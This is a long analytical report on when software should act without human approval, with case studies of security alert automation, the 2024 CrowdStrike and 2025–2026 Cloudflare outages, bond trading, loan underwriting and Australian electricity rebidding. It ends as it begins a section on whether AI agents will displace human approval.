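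The cut-off follows the same rule as for declining a card payment. If A is the extra damage an attacker would do while someone considers an alert, and F is the cost of acting on a false alert, acting without approval is better when the chance of a real attack is above F/(A + F). Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs £25 in lost working time, and waiting 15 minutes during a real attack costs £20,000. The software should act if the chance of an attack is above about 0.12%. The firm would still save money if the software wrongly isolated nearly 800 laptops for each real attack.

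Suppose a production line loses £200,000 for every hour it is idle and takes eight hours to restart. A false alarm then costs £1.6 million, even if someone spots the mistake immediately. If waiting 15 minutes during a real attack costs £500,000, automatic shutdown is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 76%. Few alerts based on one unusual event would justify that much confidence, and an engineer could settle many of them in 15 minutes.

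If an attacker could destroy the machinery, causing £20 million of extra damage, the cut-off would fall to about 7%. The factory may be able to avoid the choice by cutting the link between its office network and its control system while the machines keep running. A person can restore the link later, so software can be allowed to cut it at much lower confidence.

In a hospital, the harm from a false alarm depends on what is happening at that moment. A doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies might prescribe a dangerous drug, and restoring the records 15 minutes later would not undo the injury. Leaving an intruder in the system can also harm patients, particularly if ransomware then locks every record. Security software normally has no information about what is happening on the wards, but an administrator who phones them first can find out whether surgery is under way and have staff print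 the records they need.

Even cheap actions become expensive if the software repeats a mistake on many machines. If it wrongly flagged a common program as an attack and isolated 10,000 laptops, at £25 each, the cost would be £250,000, and the analysts could not release them all within half an hour. A firm can limit this risk by letting the software isolate, for example, 50 machines an hour without approval. A fast worm would also reach that limit, so the on-call analyst would need authority to raise it immediately.

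### What automated defence has achieved

Software already does much of the sorting at CrowdStrike, according to the company's figures. Its systems analyse seven trillion events a day and pick out about 14 million leads that might need attention. After further sorting by AI and investigation by analysts, the company sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or one for every 142,000 leads. If people spent ten seconds on each lead, more than 1,600 would have to be on duty at all times.

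These totals measure workload, not accuracy. A small alert count could mean that the software filters well or that it discards real attacks. Even a low error rate matters at this volume. If software mistakenly isolated a machine for one lead in 1,000, it would cut off 14,000 machines a day, compared with the roughly 100 alerts CrowdStrike now sends. Cloudflare's count of attacks stopped doesn't measure accuracy either, because it leaves out the genuine visitors that the filters turned away.

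Sophos reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of two days in networks it was already monitoring, compared with five days at organisations that called it in for a particular incident. Monitoring probably helped, but the comparison is rough because customers who pay for it may also have better security in other ways. The service also combines software with human analysts, so the difference can't be credited to software alone.

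In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the American military's research agency, asked teams to build AI systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the competition, so they knew some of the right answers. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, report that the seven teams in the August 2025 final together found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time. They call these flaws new, but the organisers had planted them. The teams' systems patched 43.

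The systems in the contest missed 16 planted flaws and failed to patch 11 of those they found. AI has improved since then, so the results probably understate what it can do now. The contest tested repair before an attack, when a person can review each patch without giving an intruder more time. Schneier, Adkins and Evron ask who would be liable if customers used AI to patch software without the supplier's approval, and whether the patches would be correct and compatible with other programs.

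### Is human response finished?

Dov Yoran, who runs a company that sells AI-powered investigation software, told CRN that "there's no way human-powered response is going to keep up" with automated attacks. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, said more narrowly that software could handle known threats by itself and leave new ones to people. Both companies profit from automation, but Fink's view fits the evidence better, since software is more reliable against attacks for which it has many examples.

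Sophos was sceptical that AI had changed much by late 2025. In that year's cases, its investigators confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that the victim reported before it did any harm. Kutscher also concluded that most successful intrusions in 2025 came from ordinary human and technical failures. But AI use is hard to prove after an attack, and both accounts stop before 2026. CrowdStrike has more recently described attackers using AI to find flaws and write code to exploit them. It also reports that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do. However, a lead is only a reason to investigate, and a company's own AI agents can trigger one.

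Official guidance allows both approaches. Examples published with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 include software that contains an incident automatically and staff who choose containment actions themselves. For industrial control systems, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners advised operators in December 2025 to keep people involved in decisions that rely on AI.

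Many useful defences do not depend on a fast response. In 59% of the Sophos cases, the organisation lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Sophos recommends blocking the programming language Python on computers that don't need it, because a popular set of attack tools depends on it. A manager can spend a week checking who needs Python, and software can then enforce the rule in milliseconds.

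Fear of blame can also keep an approval step in place. Paul Nguyen, who runs the security company Permiso, told CRN that analysts who take down a chief executive's email worry about getting fired. Because an analyst may bear most of the blame for a false alarm but little of the harm from a breach, they may wait for permission even when the firm would be better off acting at once. Managers can correct this by agreeing beforehand that the software may suspend any account, including their own, and by naming someone who can restore it at any hour. Ten wrongful suspensions a year, each lasting 20 minutes, would lock a chief executive out for less than three and a half hours in total.

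## Outages caused by fast security updates

Security companies can send new instructions to their customers' machines within seconds to keep up with attackers, but faulty instructions spread just as fast. Such faults caused one large outage at CrowdStrike in 2024 and two at Cloudflare in 2025. None of the changes that caused these outages needed to reach everyone at once.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

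CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack, and the company updates it in two ways. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, a set of files that define the behaviour the program looks for, skipped these stages. CrowdStrike (2024) explains that regular updates let security products adapt quickly to new threats.

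At 04:09 Greenwich time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations and does not link it to any attack in progress.

Windows crashed because Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. The written definition let rules of this type check 21 pieces of information about messages between programs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never looked it up. One of the new rules required a particular value there, which made Falcon try to read it.

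Several checks missed the mismatch, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The software that validated new rules assumed there would be 21 inputs. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position, and so did the four earlier rules, which had worked since the spring. A person reading the new rule would probably have approved it too, because it fitted the definition, but running it on one Windows computer would have exposed the fault.

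CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Staff still had to repair many of those machines by hand, because Falcon starts early when Windows loads and a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

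Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare filters its customers' web traffic partly with a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model bases its score on a list of request traits, called features. Cloudflare generates a new list every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) calls this speed critical because attackers change their tactics quickly.

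The outage began with a non-urgent change. At 11:05 on 18 November, engineers altered the permissions on a database as part of a project to make it more secure and reliable. The query that built the feature list then began returning duplicate entries. The list normally had about 60 features, and the filter had room for 200. When a list with more than 200 arrived, the software stopped with an error instead of rejecting the list and keeping the previous one.

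Visitors to many websites began seeing error pages at about 11:28. For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, every request instead received a bot score of zero, so those who used the scores to block bots also blocked genuine visitors.

Engineers were changing the database gradually, so for a while each five-minute run could produce either a good list or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. The gradual database change made the fault harder to diagnose, and it did not limit the damage because each bad list still went to every server at once.

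An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but staff did not stop the faulty lists until 14:24. Most services recovered by 14:30, after engineers sent out an old list, and the rest by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 but did not estimate what it cost customers.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was responding to a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its engineers gradually released a change that made its firewall inspect up to 1 MB of each request instead of 128 KB, to catch more attempts to exploit the flaw.

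During the release, staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. According to Cloudflare (2025), they did not need the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

The instruction triggered a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older software for years. The software skipped the test rules as instructed, then tried to use results those rules had never produced. Staff had followed the standard procedure for this kill switch, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before.

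For 25 minutes, the outage affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. Cloudflare had released the urgent protection in stages but released the non-urgent change everywhere at once.

### What a slower release would have cost

Knight Capital's 2012 fault occurred because an update missed one of eight servers. In the outages covered here, the updates reached every intended server, and a staged release would have limited the faults to a small group of servers at first. The table shows what customers would have lost if each change had taken an hour longer.

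| Change | Effect of an hour's delay |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's new rules | Data on possible attack techniques arrives an hour later |
| Cloudflare's feature list | Bot scores rely on slightly older traits |
| Switching off Cloudflare's test tool | The tool runs for another hour, perhaps holding up part of the React protection |

Only the last delay might have weakened protection against a known threat, and Cloudflare was already releasing that protection gradually. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks later, describes the tool change as part of an effort to get ahead of attackers, but concludes that changing the whole network almost instantly is "rarely necessary".

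The choice is harder when an update stops real attacks. Let p be the chance that an update is faulty, C the cost of a crash per machine and f the share of machines in the first stage. Let a be the chance per hour that a machine without the update suffers a breach the update would have prevented, B the cost of that breach and T the average delay in hours. If the first stage exposes every fault, a staged release is worthwhile when

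**p·(1 − f)·C > a·T·B**

Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty, a crash costs £500 per machine, a breach costs £100,000 and a staged release starts with 1% of machines. Staging then saves about 5p per machine on each update. If it delays updates by an average of one hour, it is worthwhile unless the delay causes a breach on more than about one machine in two million, which is about four breaches across 8.5 million machines.

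An update that only gathers data is unlikely to prevent four breaches in an hour. A filter against a worm like Slammer, which reached most of its targets within ten minutes, would be almost useless after an hour. Many software flaws fall between these extremes. If attackers exploit a flaw mainly during the first 48 hours, a one-hour delay leaves systems unprotected for about 2% of that period, and for a larger share of the attacks if they come early.

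Staging also doesn't have to reduce the number of updates. Cloudflare could still produce a feature list every five minutes and release each one over 30 minutes, with six lists at different stages at any moment. The last servers would be half an hour behind but would still get a new list every five minutes. Cloudflare already releases updates in overlapping waves to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, and did so more than 50 times in one week in spring 2026.

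### Automatic checks and human approval

Most of the remedies that the two companies adopted are automatic.

| Remedy | Company | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reject rules that need more inputs than the program supplies | CrowdStrike | Software |
| Test every field with a specific value | CrowdStrike | Software |
| Release in stages and reverse faulty changes | Both | Software at Cloudflare; CrowdStrike does not specify |
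| Let customers choose when and where updates arrive | CrowdStrike | Customers' staff, who can set a policy in advance |
| Keep the last working file if the new one is unreadable | Cloudflare | Software |
| Require extra review of code that may break company rules | Cloudflare | AI flags the code and a person reviews it |

The extra code review is the clearest new approval step, and it happens before release, when there is usually time. Having a person approve every feature list would be much less practical, because Cloudflare generates 288 a day and reviewing each for five minutes would occupy someone around the clock. Software can compare a new list with the previous one in a fraction of a second and reject it if its length has doubled.

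Automatic rollback, which restores the previous version when errors rise, would also have avoided the long search for a cause. In November the main outage lasted about 182 minutes. If the first stage had covered 1% of the same customers and software had reversed the change after five minutes, the total disruption would have been about 3,600 times smaller. This assumes the fault would have appeared immediately in the first group, as it probably would have in all three outages.

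Customers can control updates either by approving each one or by setting limits in advance. A hospital could have an administrator approve every CrowdStrike update, or it could set its ward computers to receive updates four hours after its office computers. The delay adds no work to each update and still gives staff time to notice a crash in the office. But a delay helps only if other computers install the update first. If every CrowdStrike customer delayed all its computers by four hours, a faulty update would still crash them all at the same time.

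People also need to be able to step in when automatic checks fail. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls kept engineers out of tools they needed for repairs. In November many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a service that was also down. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill on 7 April 2026.

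### How the remedies have held up

Within a week, CrowdStrike fixed the error in how Falcon reads the list. By early August 2024 it had added staged release and customer control, and two outside companies were reviewing its code. Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had finished the work that would have prevented both of its outages. Most changes to its settings now go out gradually, and software reverses them if they cause errors.

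The work caused another outage before it was finished. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that some customers use Cloudflare with their own blocks of internet addresses. Staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer asked. Cloudflare considered manual changes risky, so engineers wrote a program to regularly find and delete blocks awaiting removal. Because its request left out a value, the program received a list of every customer's blocks and started deleting them all.

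The job was not urgent, and a person working by hand probably would not have removed 1,100 blocks in 50 minutes, as the program did. Reviewers and testers also missed the error, although the code was finished 15 days before release. They had concentrated on changes made by customers and did not cover changes a program makes by itself. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

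The program withdrew the blocks gradually, so only about a quarter were gone when an engineer stopped it. This supports the case for limiting how fast a change can spread, but the outage did not test automatic rollback, which Cloudflare had not yet introduced for this system. Engineers restored the last blocks at 23:03, about five hours after the trouble began according to the company's timeline, or just over six according to its summary. Cloudflare then planned a circuit breaker that would stop any program deleting addresses too quickly.

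Cloudflare has not faced an equally clear test since it completed the work. On 26 November 2026, its customer dashboard and related services had a partial outage, but stored web pages and security filters kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). This fits Cloudflare's aim of stopping faults from spreading between services, but this fault may never have threatened the others. A long period without trouble is also weak evidence, since CrowdStrike's four earlier rules had worked too.

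### The cost of waiting is harder to see

The best argument for fast updates is that delay causes breaches, which are much harder to count than crashes. An update that crashes millions of computers is public knowledge within an hour, but a company breached because an update arrived late may not notice the intruder for days. Even then, it may be unable to tell whether the update would have helped.

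Suppose a security company delays 1,000 updates a year by four hours each, and each delay allows one extra breach that costs $1 million. The breaches would cost $1 billion a year, about as much as a $5.4 billion outage every five years. They would seem unrelated to the victims, and the company would probably receive little blame for any of them, so it could become too cautious after a famous outage.

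Cloudflare's new defaults involve a similar risk. If its bot filter has no working file, the network may now let requests through without scoring them. Most website owners would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away, but the owner of a shop under attack might prefer to close it for a few minutes. In its December report, Cloudflare said some services would probably let customers choose for themselves.

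Outages can also weaken security. Some companies bypassed Cloudflare during its November outage to keep their websites running, which may have left them without its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for these companies, including who had approved their emergency changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

A company can also make delay less dangerous by limiting what an attacker can do with an unpatched flaw, for example by separating its public website from its customer database. Cloudflare, which sells products for this purpose, argues that such design matters more than how quickly a patch arrives. The argument is sound for flaws that attackers discover before a patch exists.

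### Who paid

CrowdStrike decided how quickly to release its update, but its customers bore much of the cost of the outage. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024. CrowdStrike blamed Delta for the airline's slow recovery and said their contract limited CrowdStrike's liability.

In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its case against CrowdStrike, including a claim of gross negligence, which can override a contractual limit on damages. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the defect by testing the update on a single computer. The ruling did not decide who was at fault.

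American officials also investigated Delta over the disruption and closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

United Airlines is in a separate dispute with its insurer. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reported in July 2026 that the insurer had refused to pay for United's losses, telling a federal court in Illinois that third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The insurer would save money if the court agreed, so its statement does not establish who finally paid.

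Liability for outages would give security companies a stronger reason to test updates and release them in stages. But if they had to pay for outages and not for breaches caused by late updates, they would also have a financial reason to release urgent updates too slowly.

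## Slower markets: corporate bonds, loans and wholesale electricity

Most decisions about corporate bonds, loans and wholesale electricity can wait at least a few minutes, and a mortgage can wait for weeks. Being a microsecond faster gives nobody an advantage in these markets. Software has still taken over much of the work, so something other than a race for speed must explain why people are being removed.

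### How corporate bonds trade

A corporate bond is company debt that investors can sell to one another. A large company may have one class of shares but dozens of bonds, with different interest rates and repayment dates, and many of those bonds go days without a trade. Few attract enough buyers and sellers to fill an order book. An investor who wants to sell therefore usually finds a dealer, which is a bank or trading firm that buys the bond and tries to resell it at a profit.

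With an electronic request for quote (RFQ), the investor uses a trading platform to ask several dealers for a price on a given amount of a bond. A trader or a program replies for each dealer, and the investor picks the best price. In voice trading, the investor phones or messages a dealer and negotiates. A dealer gains nothing by answering an RFQ before its rivals, as long as its answer arrives while the investor is still waiting. Barnes says in *Roundtable debate*, an account of a February 2026 discussion among bond traders, that bond traders also have less need to hurry than share traders, because share prices can move faster.

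### Why a large sale needs secrecy

Suppose a fund wants to sell $20 million of a bond, and a dealer would pay 99.70 cents on the dollar over the phone. If the fund sends an RFQ to five dealers, competition might raise the best bid by 0.05 cents. But the four losing dealers will know that someone is selling $20 million. Those that own the bond may sell some of it quickly, and the winner will struggle to resell at a good price. If all five dealers expect this and bid 0.15 cents less, the best bid is 99.60 and the fund gets $20,000 less than it would have by phoning.

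Traders call this information leakage. It hardly matters for a $200,000 sale, because the winning dealer can easily resell the bond. The extra competition then earns the fund $100.

*Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) describes the same problem for large investors generally, and cites research suggesting that less transparent markets can make large orders cheaper. In share markets, investors can use dark pools, trading systems that hide orders until they trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports a simulation in which traders' total gains were 17% higher in a dark pool than on an exchange that displayed its orders.

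A sale does not need a person to handle it just because it must be secret or slow. Software can run a dark pool, and it helped the Flash Crash seller spread an earlier sale over several hours.

A conversation helps because it can change the investor's decision. Shaun Copeman, a trader at the investment firm Federated Hermes, told the roundtable that if a dealer cannot trade much of one bond, the two of them may discuss a related one. Dan Dewar of Invesco, another investment firm, said that when everyone else is trying to trade in the same direction, the trader may need to ask the fund manager whether to wait. An hour's delay costs little compared with a poorly chosen, poorly timed sale of $20 million of bonds.

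### Automation by trade size

In investment-grade bonds, those with a relatively low risk of default, people handle a larger share of large trades than of trades overall. Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports Barclays figures showing that RFQs accounted for 40% of all trades in 2025 and voice for 37%, the first year in which RFQs led. For blocks, meaning trades of $5 million or more, people still handled 65% of the volume. RFQs and portfolio trades, in which an investor trades a basket of bonds at once, made up the other 35%, up from 7% almost a decade earlier.

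An electronic trade may not be automated. People can send and answer RFQs by hand, and some figures for electronic trading may include trades negotiated by phone and then entered on a platform. A better measure of automation is the share of volume that algorithms handle, which is about 54% for American investment-grade RFQs on Tradeweb, a trading platform.

A person's time is hardest to justify on small trades. ICE, which runs bond-trading platforms, counted 32.3 million American corporate bond trades in 2024, up from 22.7 million in 2022. About 22 million of the 2024 trades were below $100,000. If a dealer earns 0.1% on a $20,000 trade, it makes $20, which pays for ten minutes of a trader's time at $120 an hour. The same margin on a $20 million trade is worth $20,000.

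The DESK's *Insights & Analysis* reports that the electronic share of trading also rises by five to ten percentage points during holidays and lunch hours, when human traders are away. A shortage of traders explains this better than shorter deadlines do.

Software is now handling larger trades. Morgan Stanley's algorithm can handle up to $12 million at a time, Treasury & Risk reports, and JPMorgan's limit has risen fivefold in a few years, with traders supervising. On MarketAxess, another platform, fully electronic trades above $5 million grew by 60% in the year to January 2026. Most of the growth came from RFQs open to all the platform's users, which is surprising if leakage is as costly as in the example. Investors may be using them for bonds that are easy to resell. MarketAxess gave these figures at a roundtable it supported, so it had reason to present the trend favourably.

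Automation has made trading cheaper for at least some investors. On MarketAxess, the bid-ask spread on trades above $5 million fell from about 0.076% to 0.047% in two years, though market conditions may explain part of the fall. On a $5 million trade, that is a drop from about $3,800 to $2,350. One fund manager's trader sold and bought $600 million of bonds in under an hour, a job he said would once have taken days of phone calls. Coalition Greenwich, a research company, says portfolio trading has let each trader do more without reducing the number of traders.

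Small bond trades go through without human approval because there are so many of them. Approval could return if these trades became much larger or fewer, but a longer deadline would change little. For human approval to disappear from block trades, investors would need to trust dealers' electronic offers to trade in large amounts. Jason Recordon of the fund manager Janus Henderson told the roundtable that this trust is still incomplete. Software would also have to replace the conversation about what else to trade and whether to wait.

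### Small loans and large ones

Software approves many small consumer loans within seconds, while a person usually approves a business loan or a mortgage. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for banks, has reported that about nine in ten loans on its platform are fully automated.

Loan size accounts for much of the difference. In the condition for when review is worthwhile, the loss from an error grows with the loan. Let s be the size of the loan and ℓ the share of it that the lender loses if the software wrongly approves it. If waiting costs nothing, review pays when

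**s > c/(p·q·ℓ)**

Suppose the software wrongly approves 5% of loans, the lender loses 60% of the amount lent on each of those, an officer catches 30% of the errors, and a review costs £40. On average, a review then saves more than it costs only for loans above about £4,400. Reviewing a £1,000 loan prevents an average loss of £9, which is £31 less than the review costs. Reviewing a £50,000 business loan prevents an average loss of £450.

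Mortgages don't fit this explanation as well, because the lender can sell the house if the borrower stops paying. Suppose 1% of approvals are wrong, each costs the lender 10% of the loan, and an officer again catches 30% of errors. On a £250,000 mortgage, review then prevents an average loss of £75, while two hours of the officer's time at £40 an hour costs £80. Some of the human work on a mortgage is checking documents and the property, which the lender may have to do whoever makes the final decision.

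Customers' impatience adds to the cost of reviewing small loans. Someone buying a washing machine on credit may give up if the answer takes a day. If the lender would earn £50 on each loan and a fifth of applicants leave, the wait costs £10 per applicant, more than the £9 that review saves. The lender could avoid most of this loss by paying for enough officers to answer within ten minutes. A homebuyer already has to wait for surveys and legal work, so another day usually matters less.

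Mortgage lenders compete on speed, but over days instead of microseconds. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) compared American online lenders with others, adjusting for differences between borrowers and loans. The online lenders processed applications about 20% faster, which saved about ten days. Their default rates on riskier, government-insured mortgages were about 25% lower. Borrowers who choose an online lender may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but faster processing did not appear to cause more defaults.

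### Are people better at judging borrowers?

Comparing software with loan officers is hard because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) avoided this problem by using about 1,000 mortgages that Freddie Mac, an American company that buys mortgages from lenders, had already bought. Human reviewers and Freddie Mac's software assessed the same loans, and the researchers could see how all of them turned out.

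The reviewers judged about half of the loans acceptable, while a later version of the software accepted nearly nine in ten. The loans the software accepted also defaulted less often than those the reviewers accepted, so the reviewers had turned down many borrowers who would have repaid. But the loans came from programmes for lower-income buyers, and the gap may differ for ordinary applicants. Freddie Mac also owned the software and employed some of the researchers.

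An experiment at a car-loan company supports the same conclusion. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a lender that randomly assigned applications to software or to human underwriters. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and its advantage was larger for complex loans, where one might expect human judgement to help most. However, profit measures how well the lender does, and a loan can be profitable because the borrower pays a high interest rate.

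These results suggest that adding an officer does not necessarily improve a lending decision, since the officer can wrongly flag good borrowers as risky, causing the lender to lose them.

Software can also help people decide without replacing them. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) describes a randomised trial at a Colombian bank in which committees received a credit score for each small-business applicant. The committees got through more work and needed less help from managers.

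Regulation seldom requires a person to approve a loan. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. They must also give mortgage borrowers the final terms at least three business days before the loan closes, which leaves time for a human check but doesn't require one. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically, but, as under the GDPR, the intervention can come after the software's decision.

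In lending, too, the main pressure to remove human approval comes from the volume of applications, and borrowers' impatience adds to it for small loans. A law could bring back human approval for every loan, but if each review cost £40, that would add 4% of the amount borrowed to the cost of a £1,000 loan. Lenders could drop human approval for more mortgages if software could reliably verify incomes and property values. Human approval will probably last longer for business loans, because the borrower and the bank often negotiate the terms.

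### The five-minute electricity auction

Electricity trading follows a much stricter schedule, because supply and demand on a power grid must match at every moment. In eastern and southern Australia, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs an auction every five minutes. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *State of the energy market 2022*, AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough electricity to meet demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for the region.

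Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts. Wind farms offer 600 at $0 per megawatt-hour, a coal plant offers 300 at $60, and a battery offers 200 at $150 (in Australian dollars). AEMO takes all the wind and coal power and half of the battery's, and pays all three $150 per megawatt-hour.

Each generator divides its output among ten price bands. It must fix the prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but it can move output between the bands until the auction runs. This is called rebidding. A generator with 100 megawatts in its $300 band can move them to its $20 band if its operator wants it to run.

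### What changed in October 2021

AEMO already ran the auction every five minutes before the reform. The reform changed settlement, the calculation of what generators earn. Before 1 October 2021, AEMO paid them the average of six consecutive auction prices. Since then, it has paid them the price in each five-minute interval.

Under the old rule, if the first price in a half-hour was $15,000 and the other five were $60, a gas plant that ran only for the last 20 minutes earned the average of all six, $2,550 per megawatt-hour, although each auction price while it ran was $60. Generators therefore had a strong reason to rebid at very low prices after a spike, to make sure they ran. Even if they pushed the next five prices down to the legal minimum of −$1,000, the average was still $1,667.

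The reform removed this reason to rebid. AEMO, quoted in RenewEconomy, found that price spikes were no longer usually followed by a collapse to the minimum price. AER's *Wholesale Markets Quarterly Q4 2021* (2022) also found less rebidding from high to low prices after a spike. But the reform gave generators another reason to react quickly, because a plant that misses a five-minute spike now earns nothing from it.

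Machinery slows many power plants more than human approval does. According to AER's *Wholesale markets quarterly Q3 2021*, a common type of gas turbine needs 20 to 40 minutes to reach full power. On 17 October 2021, the price in Queensland rose to about $310 at 6:10 p.m. The owner of the Oakey gas plant rebid, and the plant ran from 6:30 until nearly 8:00. A person could comfortably make that decision. A battery can respond almost at once, so the time its owner takes to decide matters much more.

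### Did the shorter clock drive people out?

AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) shows how sharply bidding increased. A bid here is either an initial offer or a rebid.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebids | 5.4 million | 73 million |
| Rebids by batteries | 2.6 million | 49 million |
| All bids by batteries, wind, solar and other newer technologies | 3.7 million | 72 million |
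| All bids by coal, gas, hydro and other older technologies | 3.1 million | 7.7 million |
| Bids per generating unit | 23,000 | 189,000 |

The average unit went from one bid every 23 minutes to one every three. The reform came between these two dates, but it can't have caused the whole increase.

Automation was already spreading before October 2021. The regulator's 2021 report cites an estimate that more than 35% of wind and solar farms had introduced automated bidding in the previous two years. In the quarter before the reform, wind and solar farms rebid four and a half times as often as a year earlier, largely to avoid paying to generate when prices were negative.

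Bidding rose when the reform began. October 2021 had 30% more energy offers than September and 40% more offers in the frequency control markets, where AEMO pays for quick adjustments that keep the grid stable. Wind, solar and battery owners also made a larger share of their rebids in the last 15 minutes before an auction. *The rise of the auto-bidder* (McArdle, 2021) gives what it calls a very rough estimate, based on the number of bids, that about 35% of all units were using automated bidding in October. The estimate may be too high because one battery can submit bids in several markets at once.

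A 30% or 40% rise is small next to the later increase. The older technologies are a better test because their plants were bidding both before and after the change. Their bids rose by 4.6 million a year from 2020 to 2025, mostly around the time the reform began. Even if the reform caused all of that rise, it would account for only about 6% of the total increase. Coal, gas and hydro plants also made fewer energy bids in 2025 than in 2021.

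Batteries account for much more, with their rebids alone making up 64% of the increase in all bids. The regulator considers the arrival of batteries and similar technologies the largest cause of the increase. A battery's owner must keep deciding whether to sell its stored energy now or save it for a higher price. AFMA (2026), an association of financial market firms, told the regulator that batteries therefore need far more rebids than conventional plants.

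The two explanations overlap, because the reform encouraged companies to build batteries by making them more profitable. Eight battery projects started operating between the announcement of the change in 2017 and October 2021. But batteries have also become cheaper, and solar power has made electricity cheap at midday and expensive in the evening, which lets batteries earn more. Australia would probably have built many of them under the old rule. The evidence suggests that the shorter settlement period had a small direct effect and an indirect effect of unknown size.

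### What people still do

The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) reports that automated bidding, with little or no human intervention, now produces the vast majority of rebids by renewable generators and batteries. People still choose the strategy. According to Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), a trader often starts a rebid by changing a setting, and the software then calculates and submits it. Fluence sells bidding software and was arguing against a proposal to label automated bids, so it had reason to stress the human role.

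The bulletin asks companies to supervise their software and keep records of why it made each bid. It treats software that sends bids directly to AEMO as riskier if the company cannot check or adjust them. The guidance is not binding, but companies remain responsible for illegal bids, including those from a supplier's software. The regulator also worries that several companies using the same program could end up raising prices together, which someone approving one company's bids might never notice.

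A five-minute deadline is long enough for a person to approve one simple bid. But a battery can take part in the energy market and ten frequency-control markets, so a person would have about 27 seconds for each and would make 3,168 decisions a day for one battery. The number of decisions and the hard deadline are a more serious problem together than either would be alone.

Many of these bids may be unnecessary. Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) found that batteries that rebid more often did not capture more of the available revenue, because accurate forecasts mattered more. But it found that late rebids were essential, so a company couldn't have a person set the bids each morning and leave them unchanged.

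The energy company Iberdrola (2026) suggested that the regulator could limit each unit to two rebids per five-minute interval. That would reduce the data but still allow each unit 576 rebids a day, too many for a person to check carefully. Stopping rebids an hour before each auction would give people more time. According to the Australian Energy Council (2018), which represents energy companies, Australia's rule-maker considered such a cut-off but preferred a rule requiring companies to bid in good faith.

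Even with a one-hour cut-off, a battery's owner would have to make 132 decisions an hour. Slower share auctions have the same problem. People could approve a plan for several hours at a time, but then the battery's bids could not change if a power station failed 20 minutes before an auction.

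## AI agents that invest, trade and write code

Most of the software described so far does one narrow job, such as pricing a share or scoring a card payment. AI agents built on language models can plan and carry out many different tasks, so they could take over decisions that people still make partly because earlier programs could not, such as choosing shares for a retired couple's portfolio. Writers on AI disagree about whether competition will remove human approval from these decisions too.

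### The argument that approval will disappear

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act will displace those that only advise, because customers usually want a result. A driver would rather be taken to the destination than read directions, and good advice about a share is worthless if it expires within microseconds.

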